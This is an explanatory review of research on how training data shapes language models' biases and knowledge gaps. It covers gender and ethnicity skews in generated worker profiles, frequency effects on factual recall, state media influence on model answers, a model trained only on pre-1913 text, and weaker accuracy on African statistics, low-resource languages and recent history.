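Most studies of bias compare how a model treats two groups, but this comparison often cannot show whether the model is wrong. A model that depicts most plumbers as men may be describing the workforce accurately. Age is easier to check because people have birth dates and governments publish age statistics. According to US census data, working women and men do not differ systematically in age. Occupations with a higher share of women do not tend to have younger workers either, since the correlation between that share and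 median age was close to zero in every year from 2011 to 2023.

The comparison with the census also shows that the pictures do not merely reflect an unequal labour market. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, yet Google's images showed men as older. The age gap in the images was also larger in occupations with higher status and pay, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.1. A general difference in how old men and women look could explain a uniform gap, but not this variation between occupations.

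The US data give women's and men's ages separately for only five broad industries, so Guilbeault and colleagues could not check individual jobs, for example by comparing female bankers in pictures with real ones. Instead, they matched 867 of their categories to occupations and averaged the pictures within each industry. This average gives every occupation equal weight, whereas the census figures give more weight to occupations with more workers. If the images overrepresent occupations in which women are younger, that could explain part of the industry gap.

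For the same reason, the 1.6-year age gap in the résumés is not an exact measure of ChatGPT's error. Women may really be slightly younger than men in some of the 54 occupations and older in others. The census also covers only one country, while the images come from many. Searches from other cities around the world showed women looking younger too, but there is no matching data on real ages to compare those results with.

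### Profiles of imaginary workers

US labour statistics do give women's share of each occupation, which allows a more detailed check. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made one in *Generating the Modal Worker* by asking four models for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1.

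The models' profiles varied far less than the real workforce does. For the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, as did 99 percent of GPT-4's. This is an extreme case of the mode amplification in Dennison's pizza example, since a job in which 80 percent of workers are men can end up with no women in the profiles. That may be harmless for someone who wants one plausible truck driver, but a company using the profiles to test a product would have no women truck drivers in its sample.

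In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the profiles reversed the real gender majority, and in 20 of those most of the profiles were of women. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, but each of the four models made most of its chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in the statistics, and 78 percent of engineers, compared with 15 percent.

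Exaggerating a male majority could not turn it into a female one, so the reversal must have another cause. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers over-corrected when they trained the models to be more diverse. Google has acknowledged tuning Gemini's image generator for diversity. Reporting bias could also explain the reversal, because a woman who becomes a head chef or engineer may be more likely to get a magazine profile than a man who does the same. The audit cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

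Averaged over occupations and models, the profiles also overstated the share of Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and of Asian workers by 12, and understated the share of White workers by 31 and of Black workers by 9. In Gemini's profiles, 99.9 percent of housekeepers were Hispanic.

Part of the White shortfall arises because US statistics can count the same person as both Hispanic and White, while the models nearly always gave a single label. The four average differences add up to −11 points instead of roughly zero, which suggests that double counting explains about a third of the White shortfall. It cannot explain the surplus of Hispanic workers, because the official Hispanic figure already includes those who are also White. The Black shortfall is smaller in percentage points but proportionally more serious, because the models left Black workers almost entirely out of many occupations.

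The audit used only one prompt, and different wording might change the proportions. Its pay results also show that a correction can make a model's output less accurate. Across the occupations with enough data, American men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. The typical gap was zero in the profiles generated by three of the four models. Equal salaries might suit a training exercise for managers, but a researcher who relied on these profiles to study pay would miss the real gap.

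## Experiments that trace model outputs to training data

Online pictures show women as younger than men, and ChatGPT makes women younger than men in the résumés it writes. The match suggests that the model learned the bias from its corpus, but does not prove it, because the people who ranked answers in post-training may have had the same bias. A corpus of trillions of tokens is also skewed in so many ways that a researcher who starts from a skewed answer can nearly always find matching text.

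Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages its model supports and the moderation rules that apply to the answers. A Chinese and an American model can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to their training data. For example, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models.

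Evidence that training data shaped a model's outputs gets stronger as researchers gain control over that data. In the weakest design, they count how often facts appear in a corpus and check whether the model gets those facts right, which shows only a correlation. Tracing particular answers to particular documents is more specific, but the model might have given the same answers without those documents. Researchers can test that by adding documents to a model's training data and comparing its answers before and after. They have the most control when they train a model from scratch on a restricted corpus, though they still need something to compare that model with.

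### Frequency and recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough, because in a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

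Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder. They used questions that people had answered while reading the relevant Wikipedia text, and people did best on the ones about rare facts. Those questions were therefore probably not confusingly worded, though looking up an answer is not the same task as remembering it.

To test whether relevant documents in the training data cause a model to answer questions correctly, the researchers trained one model on the C4 corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the corpus, and trained another model from scratch on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. The two models performed almost the same on questions that had only a few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly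 either.

This comes close to the ideal experiment, in which two corpora differ in one known respect. But the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A general decline would show up most on questions that the first model answered well. Comparing the models on common facts whose documents stayed in the corpus would have shown how much the shorter training mattered.

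The researchers also counted relevant documents in five mostly English corpora that different teams had built in different ways. Facts ranked in a very similar order across the corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others. A developer who adds a second English web corpus will therefore mostly get more text about facts that the first already covered well.

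Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to do well on rare facts. They extrapolated from 2022 models and considered only model size, so the estimate is a poor guide to what current models know.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. The tests covered 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages and were repeated at many points during pretraining. By the end, the correlation between how often a fact appeared in the corpus (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's chance of recalling it was 0.93. In English, the model recalled about 80 percent of the facts after an eighth of the training steps and improved very little with further training on the same mixture of text.

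The 0.93 figure describes facts grouped by how common they are, and frequency is less reliable for predicting whether a model knows any single fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the best rule of the form "the model knows this fact if at least so many documents contain it". The rule was right for 84 percent of the facts in Greek but only 60 percent in Spanish. They suggest that it did badly in languages with the Latin alphabet because of *cross-lingual transfer*, in which a model uses in one language what it learned from text in another.

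That explanation fits Catalan and Turkish, where most of the rule's mistakes were facts that the model got right despite having few relevant documents in its training data. It fits Spanish and French less well because, by the paper's figures, most of the mistakes there were facts that the model got wrong despite having enough documents. The likely reason is that many names are spelled the same in several languages. An English page that mentions Paris and France also counts as a French one, although it may not teach the model to answer in French.

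Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that common ways of evaluating models obscure how they do on rare knowledge. If 950 of the 1,000 questions in a test concern well-known facts, a model can average 95 percent without knowing any of the rare ones.

### Tracing answers to documents

A model's answer about a culture can be specific to that culture, borrowed from another, or so general that it would suit anyone. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a method for telling these apart and applied it to OLMo-7B's answers about 110 cultures. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from each culture probably likes to eat for dinner or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and used another model to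 pick out the foods and clothes.

The method then searches Dolma for documents that link an item to a culture. A document counts if the culture makes up at least half of the document's mentions of cultures and appears within 2,048 tokens (the most OLMo-7B can process at once) of the item. If the culture makes up between a third and half of those mentions, it must appear within two sentences of the item.

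The researchers scored each culture by dividing the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. They called an item "memorised" for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures to which the model had assigned the item. Biryani passed this test for India, but roast turkey passed it for no culture.

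The model had memorised about 46 percent of the different foods and 26 percent of the clothes for at least one culture, but on average these items made up only 4 percent of its answers about food and less than 1 percent of its answers about clothes. Most answers were items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which the model gave for more than half of the cultures. Nearly all of these common clothing words appeared in the corpus at least a thousand times as often as the memorised ones.

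Memorisation varied greatly between cultures. About 42 percent of the model's answers about Mexican food were memorised dishes, compared with none for Trinidad. Of the 110 cultures, 65 had no memorised clothing items. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model also attributed items from well-covered cultures to others, for example by describing Korean neighbours in kimonos.

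Li and colleagues object to the generic answers as uninformative, but those answers may describe people better. A Japanese neighbour is much more likely to be wearing jeans than a kimono, so a model that gave more memorised answers could sound better informed while becoming less accurate.

The cut-off also makes the method miss some links. The highest of *n* scores can be at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average. If the model mentioned an item for six or seven cultures, none of them could reach 2.6, however strong the link. The researchers use a different rule for small groups, but only for five cultures or fewer. Dishes that several cultures share are also at a disadvantage. If three cultures had equally strong links to a dish and the rest had none, the model would have to mention the dish for at least 24 cultures for any of the three to pass.

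People from eight of the cultures broadly agreed with the method's choice of typical items, more so for clothes than for food. The model's specific answers match associations in its training text, and it gives few such answers where those associations are scarce. These results are still correlational, because nobody removed the biryani documents and retrained the model.

### Adding state media to a model

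Governments shape corpora when they control the press. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to test whether this also affects models built abroad, concentrating on China. They first searched for state media text in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared these documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and nearly 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and counted a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences.

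About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

Waight and colleagues note that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because one figure covers text copied all over the web and the other covers only the pages of one website. When the researchers searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

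The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such material. The team gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of these phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The phrases were therefore probably in their training data, but this does not show that the phrases changed the opinions the models express.

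The third study is the one that tests for a cause. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o should have judged the new answer more favourable about half the time. For the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles, it did so nearly 80 percent of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

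All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The difference between the sets matters more than the 80 percent because it separates the effect of government scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese text. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. Scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

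The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much state media has changed ChatGPT's. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and Llama 2 was trained on the articles last. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to offset them, whereas a commercial model's includes a great deal. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can repeat it on those models' full training.

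### Asking the same question in two languages

If state media influences commercial models, their answers in Chinese should be more favourable to China than their answers in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. When AI models judged a wider set of answers, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for Claude Opus.

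The researchers changed only the language of the question, so the result is good evidence that language caused the difference, but weaker evidence that state media did. Even without government scripts, people writing in Chinese might describe China more kindly than people writing in English. Post-training could also differ between the languages. Chinese censorship rules are a less likely explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

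The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, so the effect is not limited to questions that researchers made up. But the team estimated that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT collection were about Chinese politics.

The last study extended the language comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

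This is a correlation between countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Their languages may have less text online, for example, or fewer translations of foreign criticism. The team also asked about the United States and China in each language and did not find the pattern, so the models were not simply more polite about everyone in those languages. The result held for most models when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. But only 10 of the 37 countries were in the two lowest categories of press freedom, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result.

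Most of the models in the paper were out of date by the time *Nature* published it, so Waight and colleagues set up a companion website with results for newer ones. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the findings held, including when they tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, on 38 countries. Across these, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. The newer models also completed many more of the state media phrases than the older ones.

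The replication makes it unlikely that the pattern was a quirk of early chatbots. However, it repeated the phrase-completion test and the comparisons between languages but not the extra pretraining, so the direct evidence of cause still comes from the two Llama models.

### State media from 136 countries

State media may matter more to a corpus in some languages than in Chinese, because so much other Chinese text is available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured how much of the FineWeb corpora comes from state media websites. In FineWeb-2, the share was 0.2 percent for Chinese and 1.0 percent for Russian, but 7.8 percent for Belarusian, 8.3 percent for Turkmen and 17.8 percent for Uyghur.

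The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found, probably because it leaves out state text that other websites have copied. If copying is as common in other languages, the true shares there would also be higher.

State media in this count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied about 59 percent of the Uyghur state media pages, or roughly a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. State media made up 6.8 percent of the Māori pages, and none of it came from government-controlled outlets. A high share of state media therefore does not always mean a high share of propaganda, but it does give a few editors a large influence over the text a model can learn from in that language.

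State media made up only 0.19 percent of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. Each outlet keeps its 2025 label in every year, so the increase reflects changes in page counts, not reclassified outlets. Labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent.

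The researchers tested what happens when a model retrieves these articles while answering, rather than training a model on them. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries involved and varying the articles each model could consult. Articles from one country's state media shifted the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments write largely for foreigners.

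The researchers chose the documents and left the models unchanged, so this is causal evidence about retrieval, not training. It still matters for coverage because a search in Uyghur draws on the same limited web as a Uyghur corpus. Connecting a model to a search engine may therefore replace one skewed source with another.

Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but made them agree least often with Wikipedia. The researchers treat agreement with Wikipedia as a measure of factual accuracy, which is debatable for disputed territories. All four models were at least two years old, and the researchers have not yet repeated the test on newer ones.

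### A model that stops in 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch using only English text dated between 1700 and 1913. The model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens. The Harvard collection *Institutional Books* supplied 97.7 percent of this corpus. The rest came from British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers, Old Bailey trials and a few smaller collections.

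Ordinary post-training would have reintroduced modern language and knowledge, because modern people or models write the example answers. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers from old passages, using only words in the passage plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge. TypewriterLM learned from those examples and then wrote questions for nearly 288,000 more answers.

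To test the cut-off, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The probability began to fall for events from around 1913, while a modern model showed no such drop. They also asked the model to explain events and say when they happened. It got 6.2 percent of the earlier events fully right and 0.1 percent of the later ones. On a looser standard that ignored the date, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent.

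This is strong evidence that the corpus limits what the model knows, since the same model answered the same kind of question about both periods. But the model also did badly on the period its corpus covers. The events came from Wikipedia's timelines, so they are events that seem important now, and a book from 1890 may have mentioned them only in passing. The corpus is also tiny by modern standards. So a model's failure to recall an event is weak evidence that the event is missing from its corpus.

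TypewriterLM scored 43 percent on an easy test of school science, compared with 77 percent for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Qwen was also trained on far more text and on cleaner copies, so the gap does not show how much the missing century of text matters. A fairer comparison would use a model of TypewriterLM's size trained on 54 billion tokens of modern English.

A test of everyday common sense gives a better idea of how training on an old corpus affects a model. Luo and colleagues removed questions that needed modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite many of the rest in older prose. Baking cookies, for example, became baking biscuits at the hearth. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

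| Model | Training text ends | Modern wording | Older wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Rewriting lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900. A change in difficulty alone would have moved all the scores in the same direction, so the change in style probably affected them. Historical models therefore seem less able partly because they are unfamiliar with the way people write today. A modern model could also seem less able when questions are written in a dialect that was rare in its training data.

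Restricting a corpus by date turned out to be difficult. TypewriterLM gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to volumes in the Harvard collection whose catalogue entries gave the year the journal or series began rather than the year the volume appeared. An article from the 1960s could therefore enter the corpus if its journal started in 1905. Talkie-1930 has a similar problem and can name the US president of 1936. Historical models are useful for testing whether AI can make discoveries or forecasts without hindsight, but even a few such leaks could spoil a test.

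Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM's outlook as only one possible worldview of 1913. Its corpus is entirely in English, comes mainly from the United States and Britain, and consists almost entirely of books kept by Harvard's library. Most people alive in 1913 never published a book. Training a second model on books of the same period from a library in Calcutta or Berlin would help show how much of TypewriterLM's outlook comes from the period and how much from Harvard's collection.

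## Errors by country, language and historical period

TypewriterLM has almost no information about events after 1913 because its corpus ends there. Current models have no such sharp boundary, so researchers ask them similar questions about many countries, languages and periods to see where the answers get worse. If a shortage of training text causes errors, models should do worst on the places and languages with the least text. They often do, but there are exceptions, and the tests themselves cause some of the differences in accuracy.

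### National statistics

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 language models from 2023 for 11 statistics, such as population and unemployment, about each of roughly 200 countries. The error was the difference between the model's figure and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 80 when the true value is 100 is an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa, and it rose steadily from 0.35 in high-income countries to 0.48 in low-income ones.

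The World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country, and Moayeri and colleagues think many of the models had probably trained on them. The 650 answers that cited the World Bank still had an average error of 0.465, so the citations were mostly invented. A model can evidently fail to learn a figure that is in its training data. Errors depended little on a country's population or the size of its economy, but they tended to be lower where output per worker was higher (a correlation of −0.40).

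The error measure may have widened the gap between regions, because it divides the difference between the guess and the true value by the larger of the two. Carbon dioxide emissions per person showed one of the largest regional differences. A guess of 0.2 tonnes for a country that emits 0.1 tonnes per person is an error of 0.5, while a guess of 14 tonnes for a country that emits 15 is an error of only 0.07. Poor countries have most of the very small values.

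*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in current models. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, and the models were asked the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, the eight models averaged 20 percent accuracy for Nigeria, 49 percent for Britain and 50 percent for the United States. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered 28 or 29 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly, compared with 66 to 79 percent of the British and American ones.

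The same question can be harder about one country than another. Nearly every British household has safe water, so a model could guess that figure without having learned it. The answers were also collected in different ways. An AI research assistant found the British and American figures online and people then checked them, a method that favours figures that are easy to find. The question writers supplied the Nigerian figures, 81 of the 100 from a single 2024 survey whose final report came out in 2025.

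Some models may have done badly because they finished training before that report appeared. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did just as badly on Nigeria's 2006 census, with 9.2 percent of answers correct. However, only three questions draw on that census. Some of the British and American figures are equally recent, so timing probably explains only part of the gap.

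The same team then tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, using 6,689 questions in English. It answered 98 percent of the questions about politics correctly and 96 percent of those about culture, but only 26 percent of those about statistics. Overall scores ranged from 29 percent for Chad to 58 percent for Morocco. The test included no countries outside Africa, so the results do not establish how much of the difficulty is specific to African countries. Afolabi and colleagues cite a benchmark on American counties in which models also did worse on numbers, answering 57 percent of narrative questions correctly but under 15.5 percent of numerical ones.

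One suggested explanation for why models learn African statistics badly is that the numbers sit in PDF tables, while corpora consist mostly of prose. But British and American statistics also come in tables. Perhaps models learn those better because journalists and bloggers repeat the figures in sentences. That would fit the experiments linking recall to the number of relevant documents, but nobody has tested it for national statistics.

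Tests of other kinds of knowledge usually show a similar geographic pattern. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models' recall of notable events with more than 23,000 questions about 23 regions and found large regional differences. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model was better at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' predictions about each country with survey results. Predictions were more accurate for countries where more people use the internet, but internet use explained only 8 to 24 percent of the variation in error, depending on the model.

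### Facts that a model knows in only one language

A model that gets a question wrong in Yorùbá may lack the fact, or it may have learned the fact in English and fail to retrieve it in Yorùbá. For example, one language model could say in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but consistently failed in English and Swahili. Asking each question in several languages helps separate the two problems.

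In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts about nine countries in seven languages. They used four-option questions about where monuments and national parks are, when wars began and when leaders were born. GPT-4, the best of the eight models in the main test, averaged 72 percent. It placed 96 percent of monuments correctly in English, 88 percent in Hindi and 81 percent in Chinese. Models often did better in English than in a country's own main language, even on questions about that country.

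The ranking of countries differed from the ranking of languages. Some models scored higher on India, China or Japan than on Germany or Spain. However, the lists of monuments, wars and leaders came from English Wikipedia, so the test covers only facts already written down in English. Some scores also look odd. For example, Llama 3 8B placed 59 percent of monuments correctly in English and 89 percent in German. This gap seems more likely to reflect how the model responded to the prompts than what it had learned.

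Afolabi and colleagues varied the country and the language together. The table shows average accuracy for the eight models.

| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About Britain | About the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yorùbá | 11% | 28% | 27% |

The study concludes that missing knowledge matters much more than language, because changing the country lowers scores by 30 points in English, while changing the language lowers them by only 9 points on Nigerian facts. But a model that answers only 20 percent of questions correctly has few points to lose. Switching to Yorùbá reduced the models' correct answers by a little under half for each of the three countries, and switching from the United States to Nigeria reduced them by about 60 percent, so the two effects are closer in size when measured proportionally.

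For the best models, missing knowledge is a larger problem than understanding Nigerian languages. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored nearly as well on questions about Britain and America in Nigerian languages as in English, whereas Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored about a third as well. The best models can therefore usually understand the questions, and their low scores on Nigeria in English show that they lack most of those facts.

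Adapting a model to a language did not teach it the facts either, and fluency in a language is poor evidence that a model knows about the people who speak it. The developers of N-ATLaS, a small Nigerian model, trained it on roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The model answered 12 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly in Hausa and 6 percent in Igbo, although evaluators had rated its Igbo writing above its Yorùbá writing.

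### Exams written for local students

Translated tests reflect the interests of whoever wrote the originals. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) instead collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages and from 86 countries, mostly from school, university, professional and driving exams. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and sorted them by how much they depend on a region. "Region-agnostic" questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. "Region-embedded" questions cover topics such as local cooking or folk instruments, which few sources outside the community describe.

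| Model | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 55.7% |

All four models did better on local knowledge in the original language than in English, whereas Tanwar and colleagues found the reverse with older models. Most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested still did better in English. A model may retrieve a local fact more easily in the language of the training text that contained it.

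Translation errors could produce the same result, since nobody checked all the English versions. The region-agnostic questions provide a rough check because their answers do not depend on local knowledge. Gemini lost 5.6 points on them in English, which suggests that translation lowered its score somewhat. Subtracting that loss from its loss on region-embedded questions leaves 6.3 points, and the same calculation leaves between 5 and 8 points for the other three models. Names of dishes and instruments are harder to translate than mathematics, so some of this remainder may also come from translation rather than from the way models store facts.

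The frontier models also scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on questions about well-documented regional facts, such as major historical events. This fits the coverage argument, but people and GPT-5.5 agreed on a question's category only 76 percent of the time, and nobody counted how many documents contain each fact.

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. About 14 percent of questions on regional facts were knowledge-dark, and in a few countries more than 30 percent were. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Most of the 23 models are much weaker than frontier models, which may answer some of these questions correctly. A mistake in an exam's answer key would also make a question look knowledge-dark.

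### Photographs of household objects

Image recognition showed a geographic gap before chatbots did. Moayeri and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Terrance DeVries and colleagues, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, as part of the evidence that such systems do worse on photographs from lower-income countries. A system that has mostly seen liquid soap in plastic bottles may not recognise an unwrapped bar on a stone ledge. Its training data can therefore include a large number of photographs labelled "soap" without showing what soap looks like in many homes.

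By 2024, the accuracy gap between European and African photographs was about three times as large in the best vision models as in the weakest. A model that recognises little anywhere cannot have a large gap, and the better models had improved on photographs from both continents, but more on the European ones. Progress on standard image tests was about two and a half times as fast as on photographs from around the world, so a developer who looked only at the standard tests would have overestimated the improvement for most users. These results predate the multimodal models of 2026 and may not describe them well.

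### Whether the language gap is closing

Models' skill in a language correlates closely with the amount of web text in that language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back again. Three other models compared the results with the originals and scored how much of the meaning had survived. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the harder sentences averaged 0.88 in German and 0.87 in French, but 0.30 in Quechua and 0.29 in Fijian. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl was 0.86.

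This correlation was almost as strong (0.84) among languages outside the Indo-European family, so similarity to English does not explain it. Maltese scored about 0.74, much higher than its tiny share of the web would predict. The European Union's professional translations probably helped, and a modest amount of such text may help more than a large amount of ordinary web text.

The gap between high- and low-resource languages is narrowing. Between the earliest and latest models in the test, the average score for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource group. The improvement in low-resource languages is large, but the rate of narrowing is uncertain because high-resource languages had little room to improve and few of the models came out before 2025.

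Translating a sentence into another language and back can hide mistakes, because the same model does both steps. It could write Fijian that no Fijian speaker would understand and still translate it back correctly. Professional linguists' judgements agreed well with the scores (a correlation of 0.78), but the linguists saw only the English sentences, not the Fijian.

Romanou and colleagues found that larger open models did better overall on the region-agnostic exam questions, but found no reliable evidence that the performance gap between English and the original language shrank with size. Better multilingual data or training may therefore explain more of newer models' progress in small languages than size does.

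Burkert and colleagues also asked linguists to write sentences with errors specific to each language, then kept the sentences that several models got wrong. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36. It scored 0.94 on ordinary errors, so the low figure reflects how the sentences were chosen. Nearly all models did no better than guessing in Japanese and Polish, while most did better in Kinyarwanda and Nepali. Each language had its own sentences, and the Japanese ones happened to be harder, so these results are not evidence that the models know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese.

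### Historical periods

In the largest test of their historical knowledge, models did worse on recent history than on earlier periods, even though more text exists about recent history. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), tested seven models on about 36,000 facts from Seshat, a database of past societies that historians and research assistants have compiled since 2011. The questions asked whether a society had, for example, writing or a certain weapon. Models chose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

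A program that always answered "present" would have been right 47 percent of the time, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for each of the four possible answers and averaged the results. Guessing scores 25 percent on this measure. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 46 percent. It had scored 95.8 percent on a widely used test of high-school world history, which shows how much a model's apparent knowledge depends on the questions it is asked.

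GPT-4 Turbo scored 55 percent on questions about societies from 8000 to 6000 BCE but 39 percent on those about societies since 1500 CE. General knowledge may explain some of this difference. Anyone who knows roughly when people invented gunpowder can say that a village in 7000 BCE had no cannon, without knowing anything about the village. Saying whether a particular kingdom had cannon in 1550 is harder. The high scores on early periods are therefore weak evidence that models have learned more about them.

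Differences between regions were smaller. GPT-4 Turbo scored 49 percent on Latin America, 44 percent on Europe, 43 percent on sub-Saharan Africa and 38 percent on Oceania. It would have scored highest on Europe if accuracy depended only on how much training text covers each region. But Seshat relies mainly on English-language scholarship, so a mostly English corpus could contain the facts behind all the questions. Historians may also have recorded finer distinctions about European societies, which would make questions about them harder.

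These scores are old. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists results only for the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences and humanities, found no systematic history tests of models trained to reason at length before answering. The 46 percent score therefore does not show the limit of what a model can do in late 2026.

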